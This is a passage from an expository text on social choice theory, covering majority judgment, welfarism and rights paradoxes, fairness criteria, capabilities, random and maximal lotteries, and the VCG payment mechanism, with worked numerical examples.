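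Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a voting method called *majority judgment*, which uses the other grades to break ties between options with the same median. They proved that voters can't gain by exaggerating if they want each option's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think it deserves. The reason is the same as under the median rule for budgets.

However, voters in an election usually care more about who wins than about the grades. Voter 1 prefers A, but B wins. If voter 1 calls B terrible instead of good, B's median drops to poor and A wins. In a simple majority vote between A and B, no voter would have had a reason to lie, and A would have won because voters 1 and 3 prefer it. Median grading can therefore reward dishonesty and elect an option that most voters like less, even when there are only two options.

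Median grading also assumes that grades mean the same thing to everyone. Balinski and Laraki insist that voters need a common language of grades. Suppose voter 1's "good" means what the others call "poor". If we translate this grade into the others' terms, B's median becomes poor and A wins, although nobody has changed their opinion of either option.

The philosopher Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if people's standards for awarding grades can differ enough, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies again. The grades then contain no more information than the rankings behind them, as was the case with cardinal utilities when each person had a separate scale. Examiners can reduce this problem by grading the same scripts and discussing where they disagree. A large electorate cannot do this, and no one can tell from the ballots alone whether one voter's "good" means the same as another's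 "poor".

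## What information besides utility can a social judgment use?

A group can escape Arrow's theorem by comparing people's utilities, but these comparisons don't let it consider anything besides utility. *Welfarism* is the view that we should judge social states only by the utilities people have in them. On this view, rights and equality matter only through their effects on utility.

Suppose Peter has a utility of 10 and Paul has 4. A tax would change these to 8 and 7, and so would a theft, if Paul robbed Peter of the same amount and felt no guilt. A welfarist who approves of the tax must also approve of the theft. The welfarist could reply that theft spreads fear, which lowers utility, but then the objection to theft depends entirely on its side effects.

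Welfarism is even cruder when a group knows only how people rank the options. A rule that uses only these rankings must treat a transfer from a rich Peter to a poor Paul the same as one from a poor Peter to a rich Paul, because Peter and Paul each have the same preferences in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Samuelson's comment on a similar case: "One need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement."

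### How Arrow's conditions lead to welfarism

For rankings, the formal version of welfarism is *strong neutrality*, which requires a rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever people's preferences over one pair match their preferences over the other. IIA is weaker because it applies this requirement only to the same pair in different profiles, so it does not link judgments about different pairs.

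Neutrality requires a social ranking to depend only on people's preferences, not on what the options are. Arrow's conditions don't include neutrality, but together they imply most of it. His proof showed that a coalition that can decide the ranking of one pair of options can decide every pair, whatever the options involve. Sen stresses that Arrow derived this restriction and did not assume it. Facts about the options can still affect the social ranking, but only where the dictator is indifferent.

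A similar argument applies to social welfare functionals. Suppose options S and T give people certain utilities in one profile, and S\* and T\* respectively give them the same utilities in another. An unrestricted domain includes a third profile in which S and S\* both give people the utilities that S gave them in the first, and T and T\* both give them the utilities that T gave them. If the rule ranks two options equally whenever each person has the same utility in both, it must rank S against T in this third profile as it ranks S\* against T\*. IIA requires the rule to rank each pair in its original profile as it does in the third, so only the utilities can affect the ranking.

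The third profile may be the doubtful step, since it might require Peter to be as well off when poor as when rich. Roberts (2006) notes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that an unrestricted domain is reasonable only if we describe the options loosely. If we already describe Peter's well-being as adequate in one state and inadequate in another, a rule doesn't need to cover the case in which he is better off in the second.

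### Rights against unanimity

Weak Pareto is itself a limited form of welfarism, because it lets preferences settle the matter whenever everyone agrees. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) starts from the common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want to sleep on your back, it should not matter that most of your neighbours would rather you slept on your belly. Sen showed that even unanimous decisions can conflict with this kind of freedom.

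His example concerns two people, Lewd and Prude, and a controversial novel, *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank three possibilities, best first:

- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it
- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it

If Lewd may decide whether Lewd reads the book, society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". If Prude may decide whether Prude reads it, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so weak Pareto puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", and the three rankings form a cycle.

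The problem does not depend on this story. Suppose person 1 has the final say between a and b, and person 2 between c and d. Person 1 ranks the options d, a, b, c, and person 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. Society must then rank a above b because person 1 does, and c above d because person 2 does. Both people rank b above c and d above a, so by weak Pareto society must too. These four rankings form a cycle. Sen's theorem is that no rule can accept every profile, avoid cycles, satisfy weak Pareto and give at least two people the final say over one pair each.

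Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result does not use IIA as a separate condition. Comparing people's utilities doesn't help much either, because, as Sen points out, your claim to decide how you sleep does not rest on your caring about it more than your neighbours do.

### Waivers and game forms

The paradox disappears if nobody has meddlesome preferences about other people's private lives. But rights matter most when somebody wants to interfere. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that the same paradox arises for Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and that restricting preferences is a less convenient way to avoid it there.

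Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude could insist on not reading the book, but Lewd could then insist on reading it, which is Prude's worst outcome. Prude therefore does better to waive the right and read the book. In general, Gibbard's rule suspends a person's right to reject an option if other people's rights and unanimous preferences could then lead to something that person likes no better than the rejected option.

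This removes the cycle, but someone who has a reason to waive a right may still not agree to waive it. Prude, for example, might think it wrong to read an offensive book just to keep it from Lewd. A bargain between them would also be hard to enforce, since somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading.

Wulf Gaertner, Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura objected in 1992 to Sen's description of rights. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's choice, and Ann wants to match. She picks blue and he picks white. Ann would have preferred that both wear white, an outcome that differs only in her own shirt, so her preference over a private matter has not prevailed. Yet nobody has interfered with her choice. On this view, we should describe rights as game forms, which specify what each person is free to do without guaranteeing any particular result.

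That seems a better description of many rights, but it does not remove the conflict with weak Pareto. If Lewd and Prude each follow their own taste in reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Sen accepts that liberty includes a fair process, but thinks it also includes the opportunity to get what we want in our private lives. He proposes weighing liberty against unanimous desires, partly by asking which of those desires people themselves think should count. Lewd may want Prude to read the book without thinking this wish should affect what society does.

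### Can a fair rule respect unanimity?

In 2001 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the conflict to nearly every consideration besides utility. Suppose each person is equally well off under either of two policies, but a rule ranks the first higher because it is fairer. If everyone then gets an extra penny under the second policy, everyone prefers the second, but the rule still ranks the first higher unless tiny changes can abruptly alter its ranking.

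A rule could use fairness only to break exact ties, but then fairness would rarely matter. Someone who values rights could also accept that weak Pareto sometimes fails, as Sen does. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a third approach, which lets fairness determine how we compare people's situations. In *Social Choice and Just Institutions* (2007), he rejects the common view that social choice is impossible without comparisons of well-being.

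An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share than their own. Checking for envy doesn't require comparing people's utilities, because each person judges all the shares by their own preferences. In Fleurbaey's example, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The question is whether to transfer one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann.

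Suppose Ann and Bob both think seven apples are worth nine oranges. Ann has seven more apples than Bob and he has nine more oranges than she does, so neither envies the other. After the transfer, Ann has nine more apples and Bob has only seven more oranges, so he envies her. If both instead think nine apples are worth seven oranges, Ann envies Bob before the transfer and neither envies the other afterwards.

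A group that wants to avoid envy should reject the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second. But in both cases Ann wants the transfer and Bob opposes it, so IIA requires the same decision. The cases differ only in how Ann and Bob would feel about swapping baskets, and IIA excludes this information.

Fleurbaey recommends a condition called *weak independence*. It lets the ranking of two options depend on people's preferences between them and on which other options each person considers exactly as good as either one. This information is enough to detect envy. If we know every basket that Ann considers exactly as good as hers, and she always prefers more fruit, we can work out whether she would rather have Bob's.

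Avoiding envy can't be the only aim. If Ann and Bob get two apples and two oranges each and the rest rots, neither envies the other. Both would be better off if Ann had five of each fruit and Bob four, but Bob would then envy her. A better rule, based on an idea that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler published in 1978, uses the fraction of all the fruit that each person would consider as good as their own basket. It ranks allocations by the smallest of these fractions.

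There are 13 apples and 13 oranges in total. When seven apples are worth nine oranges, each basket starts at half the total value, and the transfer lowers Bob's to about 42%, so the rule rejects it. When nine apples are worth seven oranges, the transfer raises Ann's basket from about 42% to half, so the rule approves it. The rule also satisfies weak Pareto, because a change that everyone prefers raises everyone's fraction. Kaplow and Shavell's argument does not apply, because the rule never ranks one allocation above another that everyone finds equally good.

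Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*, argue that dividing allocations into fair and unfair already ranks them, in two levels. They were replying to economists, who had often explained the success of such fairness criteria by saying that the criteria only pick out good allocations, whereas Arrow wanted a complete ranking. They prove that if the two-level ranking satisfies IIA, the same allocations must count as fair whatever people prefer.

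Suppose Ann gets all the fruit. Since everyone wants more, each person ranks this allocation against any other the same way in every profile, so by IIA the group must too. If giving Ann everything is unfair, any allocation that is fair in one profile must therefore be fair in all of them. A similar argument covers the case in which giving Ann everything is fair. Fairness criteria therefore succeed mainly because they violate IIA. Having only two levels, fair and unfair, helps a little, because such a ranking can satisfy only a weakened Pareto condition and needs less information than a full ranking.

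Ranking allocations by the smallest fraction has the same drawback as leximin, since a tiny gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses to others. Fleurbaey and Maniquet, in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, write that giving the worst-off a more moderate priority would require utility functions that are very hard to construct. They call absolute priority for the worst-off the only "simple" approach, but add that there are many ways to decide who is worst off, including some that would suit free-market libertarians.

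### From income to capabilities

Equal shares of fruit, or of income, may still leave people with unequal lives. Someone who needs kidney dialysis can have an income well above the poverty line and still be unable to afford a decent life. Sen therefore proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life.

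Sen also doubts that utility is a good measure of deprivation, because people who expect little may learn to be content with little. In data from Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widows hardly ever reported "indifferent health", while widowers often complained of it. People in the Indian states with the worst schools and health care typically reported the least illness, and people in Kerala, which had some of the best, reported the most. A welfarist could respond that reported satisfaction is a poor measure of utility, but this response is weaker if people really have adjusted their desires.

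For poverty measurement, this means looking at how people convert income into opportunities. The same income provides fewer opportunities to someone who is often ill or lives in an area with frequent floods or high crime. It may also provide fewer in a rich society, where taking part in ordinary life requires more possessions. The United Nations Development Programme has used observed living conditions to compare countries since 1990. Its later multidimensional poverty index counts people as poor if their households are deprived in at least a third of ten weighted indicators, including nutrition, schooling and clean water.

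Sen also criticized the usual measure of poverty, which counts the people below a line. Suppose the line is 100 and two people have incomes of 90 and 40. If we take 10 from the poorer person and give it to the other, the number of poor people falls from two to one, although the poorest person is now poorer. Sen proposed a measure that gives more weight to the largest shortfalls, and later preferred Anthony Shorrocks's variation on it. For these two people, Shorrocks's method counts the larger shortfall three times and the smaller one once. The transfer raises the weighted total from 190 to 210, so measured poverty goes up.

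Sen does not want to abandon income data, which are often the best available and can explain famines that occur without much decline in food production, because people starve when their incomes collapse. Capabilities also create a new aggregation problem, since someone must decide how much schooling makes up for worse health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when well-being has several dimensions, attractive rules require comparisons between dimensions as well as between people. Sen would settle for the comparisons on which different reasonable views agree, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

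### The limits of more information

Roberts argues that even with a lot of information about utility, rules can't reflect many concerns about distribution. Suppose we can compare both utility levels and differences between people, but the common zero and unit are arbitrary. If a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally, it must also rank (10, 10) equally with (9, 12) and (6, 18), because changing the zero and unit turns one comparison into another. In each case, one person's gain is twice the other's loss. The rule therefore can't require a larger gain per unit of loss as inequality grows. It also can't treat a poor society differently from a rich one, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility must not change the ranking.

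The same kind of information makes it hard to weigh utility against anything else. Suppose a rule adds up utilities and gives a bonus of 2 to any state without coercion. A free state with a total of 11 then beats a coercive state with a total of 12, by 13 to 12. If we measure utility in units one tenth the size, the totals become 110 and 120, and the coercive state wins by 120 to 112. The bonus makes sense only if we have an independent way to fix the unit of utility.

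Dropping the Pareto condition does not remove this difficulty. Roberts shows that information besides utility can still affect whose utility counts, but little else. For example, a rule could judge coercive states by the utility of the worst-off person and free states by that of the median person. This rule favors freedom somewhat, but not when everyone within each state is equally well off.

Adding up utilities requires knowing more than the order of people's gains and losses. Suppose person 1 gains more from a change than person 2 loses, and more than person 3 loses. We can't tell from this whether the gain exceeds the two losses combined. Roberts points out that comparisons with further options can reveal the sizes of the gains and losses, so the utility numbers already contain information about "irrelevant" alternatives. If we knew only the order of the gains and losses and could not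 use other options, the only rule meeting the rest of Arrow's conditions would add up the utilities of two people and ignore everybody else.

How serious these limits are depends on why the information is missing. An official can use people's incomes, health and choices to estimate a comparison that is meaningful but unknown, but no evidence can supply one that has no meaning. Roberts suggests that even the Borda count can be seen as a utilitarian's best guess when only rankings are available. Such estimates involve some guesswork and conflict with an unrestricted domain. An official who infers from people's incomes that a hungry person will gain more from a meal than a well-fed one has ruled out some logically possible profiles.

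## What is gained by choosing with a lottery?

A group that decides by ballot has to worry that voters will misreport their preferences. It can keep its ballots but use a rule that gives each option a probability instead of naming a winner, and let a random draw settle the choice. Some use of chance is hard to avoid anyway. If Ann wants A and Ben wants B, any fixed choice favours one of the people or one of the options, while a coin toss treats both people and both options equally.

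### Honest lotteries

Knowing how someone ranks options does not tell us how they rank lotteries over those options. Gibbard therefore assumed that voters submit rankings but judge lotteries by their own expected utility. He counted a rule as strategyproof only if no voter could gain from a false ranking, whatever utilities fitted the true one. Three of his examples pass this test:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose its first option.
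- Put the names of the options in a hat, draw two, and use the ballots to hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

Under the first rule, your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then your first choice wins. Under the second, ranking the two drawn options falsely can only help the one you like less. Gibbard called these rules unattractive, but he proved that no strategyproof rule can be very different. If ballots have no ties, every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or can only choose between two particular options.

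The proof starts by showing that when Ann reorders her top three options among themselves, their total probability can't change. If it did, and Ann liked all three almost equally and cared little for the rest, she would report whichever order gave the higher total. The same goes for her top two, her top four and so on, so swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can only shift probability from one to the other.

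Now suppose Ann swaps X and Y. The resulting change in X's probability can't depend on how Ben orders Y and Z, because that order doesn't affect X's probability before or after the swap. The change can depend only on Ann's ballot and on how the others order X and Y. Gibbard showed that these two influences add up. Ann's ballot accounts for the part of the mixture that single voters control, and the others' order of X and Y accounts for the part confined to pairs of options.

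One such mixture, related to the Borda count, draws two options at random and lets a randomly drawn voter choose between them. Each option's chance of winning is then proportional to its Borda score. In the earlier election where three voters ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A, B wins with probability 7/15, A with 6/15 and C with 2/15. This rule is strategyproof, as Brandt points out in *Rolling the Dice* (2017), although electing the option with the highest Borda score is not. But it sometimes elects C, which all five voters like less than B.

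Suppose the group requires that an option have no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option to it. With three or more options, this excludes every rule that can choose only between a fixed two, since everyone might prefer a third to both. Only mixtures of dictators remain, a result Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. Such a rule, called *random dictatorship*, draws a voter with fixed probabilities and chooses that voter's favourite. Gibbard's first example, drawing a ballot from a hat, is the case where all voters have the same chance.

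### The missing compromise

Under random dictatorship, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, everyone has the same chance of deciding, and a minority of 40% gets its way 40% of the time, rather than never as under majority rule. However, the majority gets its way less often. If two of three voters prefer A to B, majority rule satisfies two thirds of the voters, while random dictatorship satisfies five ninths on average.

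There is a worse problem when the options include a good compromise. Suppose Ann and Ben have these utilities:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The draw gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while C would give them both 0.9. C can't win because nobody ranks it first. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives an example in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but all rank the same option second, and random dictatorship never chooses that option.

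Changing the odds does not help. If Ann's ballot has a 70% chance and Ben's has 30%, the draw gives Ann 0.7 and Ben 0.3, so both still prefer C. Gibbard used this kind of example to prove that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery worse for everyone than some other lottery must have an ordinary dictator.

Rankings don't show that C is worth 0.9, so we might ask for utilities instead and choose a compromise whenever both people prefer it to the draw. But Ann could then threaten Ben with a worse draw. Add a fourth option, D, which Ann likes no more than B, and suppose Ben's utilities are 1 for B, 0.6 for C, 0.3 for A and 0 for D. If Ann is honest, the draw between A and B is worth 0.65 to Ben, so he prefers it to C, and Ann gets 0.5. If she pretends that D is her favourite, with C close behind, the draw is between D and B and is worth only 0.5 to Ben.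 Ben now prefers C, so C is chosen and Ann gets 0.9.

Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, even if voters report utilities, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that always chooses an option when everyone ranks it first. Dutta and colleagues gave a shorter proof and found that other rules become possible if differences in utility can't be smaller than some fixed amount. As that amount shrinks towards zero, these rules must converge on random dictatorship.

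Lotteries help more when voters' preferences share a structure. In *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions*, Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2016) looked for strategyproof lottery rules that use only first choices, always choose a unanimous favourite, and give a compromise some chance when two equal blocs of voters have different favourites but the same second choice. If the set of allowed rankings is rich enough, such a rule exists only when preferences are single-peaked, either along a line or along the branches of a tree. For Ann and Ben, one such rule places a phantom voter at a random position on the line A–C–B and chooses the median of the three voters' positions, which gives C one chance in three.

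### Maximal lotteries

Gibbard's theorem implies that no strategyproof lottery rule always elects the Condorcet winner, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. A group that cares more about following majorities than about strategyproofness can use *maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984.

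Maximal lotteries come from a game in which two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. The player whose option would win a majority vote between the two receives the margin of victory from the other player. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name it. If the majorities form a cycle, an opponent who can predict a player's choice can name an option that beats it, so the players should choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that a player who chooses with those probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent names.

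Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 30 and C beats A by 20. If the opponent names A, the lottery gains 20 when it picks C and loses 10 when it picks B. To break even, it must pick B twice as often as C. If the opponent names B, the lottery gains 10 when it picks A and loses 30 when it picks C, so it must pick A three times as often as C. The probabilities are therefore 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. They also break even against C, because 30 × 1/3 equals 20 × 1/2. Equal probabilities would lose to B by nearly 7 points on average.

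In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B narrowly, B beats C by a large margin, and C beats A by a margin in between. A then gets the highest probability, which may seem odd because its victory is the narrowest and Borda's system would elect B. But B's large victory over C makes B a tempting choice in the game, and this favors A because A beats B. The game explains where the probabilities come from, but it doesn't show why a group should want to use them.

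John von Neumann proved in 1928 that games of this type always have an optimal way to randomize, so every profile has a maximal lottery. There is only one if the number of voters is odd and their rankings have no ties. Researchers in several fields have since rediscovered the idea. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI training method that optimizes against people's pairwise preferences in a similar way.

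### Conditions that no longer conflict

The main argument for maximal lotteries comes from two conditions that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) study in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. *Population-consistency* requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. *Composition-consistency* concerns near-copies, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding copies must not change the other options' probabilities, and the copies must split their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

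No reasonably decisive rule that only names a winner or a set of tied winners can meet both conditions. Borda's system fails the second condition. In the five-voter election, B and C are next to each other on every ballot, yet adding C changes the winner from A to B.

Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner fail the first condition. Suppose there are six voters, two with each of the rankings in Condorcet's example, and three more voters, two who rank B, A, C and one who ranks A, B, C. For the first six alone, a rule that treats voters and options equally must declare a three-way tie. For the other three, it must elect B, their Condorcet winner. Since B is a winner in both groups, population-consistency requires it to be a winner in the combined group. But among all nine voters, A beats both B and C by five votes to four, so A must win alone.

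With lotteries, this conflict disappears. The six voters choose an equal chance of A, B and C, while the other three choose B for certain. The two groups don't agree, so the condition does not apply. When two groups do share a maximal lottery, it at least breaks even against every option in each group. The combined group's margins are the sums of the two groups' margins, so the lottery at least breaks even there too.

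Brandl and colleagues proved that, under mild technical requirements such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Random dictatorship satisfies the first but not the second. Suppose two of Condorcet's three voters prefer one copy of C to another, but the voter who ranks both copies above A and B prefers the other copy. Under random dictatorship, the less popular copy then gets the whole one-third chance. Cubing the majority margins before playing the game preserves composition-consistency but violates population-consistency. In the cycle above, it would raise A's probability to 75% and lower C's to about 3%.

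That proof described electorates only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, under weaker technical conditions. The extension still requires an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite and contains at least four options, other rules also qualify, though the lotteries they choose are at least approximately maximal.

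### Arrow's conditions without transitivity

Arrow noted in 1951 that people who can choose between two options can also choose a lottery over them. He thought his paradox "might be resolved by such a broader concept of rationality". Brandl and Brandt developed this idea in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017). They keep IIA and a strong form of the Pareto condition, and they require the rule to treat voters equally, which is a stronger condition than Arrow's ban on dictators. But they drop the requirement that the group's preferences be transitive.

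Instead, preferences over lotteries must be continuous and convex. Continuity means that a tiny change in probabilities can't reverse a strict preference. Convexity means, among other things, that if two lotteries are both better than a third, any mixture of them is better too. Together these conditions ensure that at least one lottery over any given set of options is unbeaten. With five or more options and a mild symmetry condition, exactly one rule meets all the requirements, and its unbeaten lotteries are the maximal lotteries. Unlike in voting by rounds, no one has to set the order of the votes.

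However, the rule works only if people compare two lotteries by asking which is more likely to give the better option when we draw once from each. Suppose Ann ranks A above C and C above B. A coin toss between A and B is as likely to give her something better than C as something worse. She must therefore be indifferent between the coin toss and getting C for certain, whether she likes C almost as much as A or barely more than B.

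The rule therefore can't take account of how much Ann and Ben like the compromise. Every majority vote between their three options is a tie, so every lottery is maximal, including both the coin toss and C. The rule does better with the 1,000 voters, because their shared second choice beats every other option by 999 votes to 1.

Judging lotteries this way can also produce cycles within one person's preferences. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and compares three lotteries:

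- Lottery 1 gives C for certain.
- Lottery 2 gives A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- Lottery 3 gives B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

Lottery 1 beats lottery 2 because lottery 2 is more likely to give D than A. Lottery 2 beats lottery 3 because its result is better than lottery 3's 40% of the time and worse 36% of the time. Lottery 3 beats lottery 1 because it gives B 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments that support this account of how people choose, and argue that a group doesn't need transitivity if it can always find an unbeaten option.

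Someone who thinks people should follow expected utility theory will find this less persuasive. Under that theory, Arrow's conflict returns unless each voter divides the options into just two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The solution is then *approval voting*, which ranks options by how many voters find them acceptable.

### When is chance acceptable?

Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. The voter in the earlier example, who ranked C, B, A, could create a cycle by reporting C, A, B. Under maximal lotteries, this lie replaces a certain win for B with an equal chance of each option. If the voter's utilities are 1 for C, 0.2 for B and 0 for A, their expected utility rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Brandl and colleagues write that maximal lotteries can't be manipulated when there is a Condorcet winner, but this is true only for voters who judge lotteries the way the Arrovian result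 requires. Such a voter would be indifferent between the gamble and B.

Brandt describes a wider conflict between honesty and efficiency when voters may rank options as tied. With at least four voters and at least four options, no lottery rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike can meet two fairly weak conditions. The first rules out a lottery only if it is inefficient for all utilities that fit the voters' rankings. The second rules out a lie only if it benefits the liar for all utilities that fit the liar's true ranking. Researchers found the proof with a computer's help, and a proof-checking program verified it.

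Chance itself may be a bigger obstacle. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot, but Brandl and colleagues expect many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy. They consider lotteries better suited to frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. Over many such decisions, good and bad luck tend to even out.

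Maximal lotteries would rarely use chance in political elections, since nearly all those Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner, while random dictatorship would use it in nearly every election. Still, the rare draws could be hard to defend. In the 2021 Minneapolis council election, a maximal lottery based on the margins among the three candidates in the cycle would have given Worlobah a 72% chance of winning, Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. If Gordon had won the draw, Arab's supporters could have pointed out that more voters preferred Arab to Gordon.

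A majority may also object before the draw. With Condorcet's three voters, the maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, so they would outvote voter 2 to transfer B's chance to A. Brandt notes that when there is no Condorcet winner, for any lottery there is another that some majority prefers. Maximal lotteries are unbeaten only when lotteries are compared by the average margin between the options drawn.

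A group dividing money or time can avoid the draw by treating the probabilities as shares. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing among four budgets, where A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each, C 2/3 and D zero, so the delegates could adopt an average of the budgets with those weights. This treats a blend of two budgets like a chance of getting either one, which is often wrong, since half a bridge may be worth less than an even chance of a whole one.

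## How can payments make honest reporting the best policy?

No strategyproof lottery could give Ann and Ben a compromise that both preferred, because each could gain by exaggerating. Payments can remove this incentive by charging each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Schummer and Vohra observe in *Mechanism Design without Money* (2007) that allowing payments between people makes many more strategyproof rules possible.

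### Money as a common unit

The standard theory assumes *quasilinear utility*, meaning that a person's utility is the value they place on the chosen option plus the money they hold. If Ann values a library at $20 and pays $5 for it, she gains $15. A dollar is worth the same to her whichever option wins and however much she has already paid.

People can still rank the options in any order and by any margin, but the assumption restricts how they rank combinations of options and payments. Under it, nobody would rather pay $10 for the library than get it for free. And if Ann would pay $40 more for a bridge than for a library when the library is free, she would also pay $40 more when the library costs $100. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because an outcome now includes the payments and people can't rank such outcomes in every possible way.

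Money also provides a common unit. Suppose Ann prefers a bridge to a library by $40, while Ben and Cy each prefer the library by $30. Without payments, neither option is better for everyone, but if Ben and Cy each give Ann $25 in return for the library, all three are better off than with the bridge. Gershkov and colleagues point out that once people can make payments, Pareto efficiency requires the option with the largest total value. Kaldor's compensation test also can't give contradictory results here, because payments don't change any option's total value.

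### Charging people for the harm they cause

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, combines ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports a value for each option, and the option with the largest total wins. Each person then pays the loss they cause the others, which is the highest total the others could have had without that person, minus the others' total for the winning option.

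Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy report these values, in thousands of dollars, after subtracting their shares of the building costs:

| | Bridge | Park | Library | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Cy | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

The library wins with 80 and would still win without Ann, so she pays nothing. Without Ben, the bridge would win with 60, while the library is worth only 50 to Ann and Cy. Ben's presence costs them 10, so he pays 10. By the same calculation, Cy pays 10. After payments, each of the three gains 20.

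Ann would prefer the bridge if it were free, and she can get it by reporting that it is worth 90 to her. But this deprives Ben and Cy of a library worth 60 to them, so she must pay 60, and her gain falls from 20 to zero.

In a VCG auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the two highest bids are 10 and 8, so the winner pays 8. Changing the winning bid doesn't affect the price unless it changes who wins.

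### Why honesty is always best

Under VCG, Ann in effect faces a price list that depends only on what Ben and Cy report. The bridge costs her 60, the park 10 and the library nothing. At these prices she would gain nothing from the bridge, lose 10 on the park and gain 20 from the library. An honest report gets her the library, her best option at these prices, and no lie can change the prices.

This works for any number of people and options. Let M be the highest total that the others could have without Ann, according to their reports. If option x wins, Ann pays M minus the others' reported total for x. Her gain is therefore:

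her true value for x + the others' reported total for x − M

Ann can't affect M, so she wants the option that maximizes the sum of the other two terms. If she reports honestly, VCG chooses that option. This holds even if others are dishonest, so Ann doesn't need to guess what they will report.

### Is there another way to do it?

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977) that any mechanism that always chooses the option with the largest total value and gives everyone a dominant action must belong to a family that Groves described. Mechanisms in this family differ from VCG only in adding to each person's payment an amount that doesn't depend on that person's own report.

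Ann's choice between the bridge and the library shows why. Ben and Cy together value the library 60 more than the bridge, so the bridge should win only if Ann values it more than 60 above the library. If the bridge cost her only 50 more than the library, she would lie to get it when she valued it 55 more. If it cost her 70 more, she would lie to avoid it when she valued it 65 more. The difference in price must therefore be exactly 60. A mechanism can add the same amount to all Ann's prices, and this amount may depend on what Ben and Cy report, but it can't change her prices in any other way.

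Green and Laffont allowed people to have any values. Holmstrom (1979) showed that the result also holds on much smaller domains, as long as any permitted set of values can be changed smoothly into any other.

### The money left over

VCG collected a total of 20 from Ben and Cy. Sharing this money among the three would undermine their incentive to report honestly. If each gets a third, Ann receives 6.67. If she reports 75 for the bridge instead of 60, the library still wins, by 80 to 75, and she still pays nothing. But without Ben the bridge would beat the library by 75 to 50, so his payment rises to 25, and so does Cy's. Each person's refund rises to 16.67, so Ann gains 10 by lying.

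A refund avoids this problem if it depends only on other people's reports, but such refunds can't always add up to exactly the amount collected. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben each value a proposed project at either 10 or −20. Every mechanism in Groves's family gives each person the other's reported value if the project goes ahead, plus an adjustment that depends only on the other's report.

If Ann and Ben both report 10, the project goes ahead and they receive 20 between them before adjustments. In the other three cases there is no project, and they receive nothing before adjustments. Each person has two possible adjustments, one for each report the other might make. All four adjustments appear once if we add the case where both like the project to the case where both dislike it, and once if we add the two cases where they disagree. To balance the budget every time, these four adjustments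 would have to total −20 in the first sum and zero in the second, which is impossible.

This is an instance of what economists usually call the Green–Laffont impossibility, although Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker also proved versions of it. In *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (1980), Walker showed that, in the settings he studied, any strategyproof mechanism gives Pareto-inefficient outcomes at virtually every profile.

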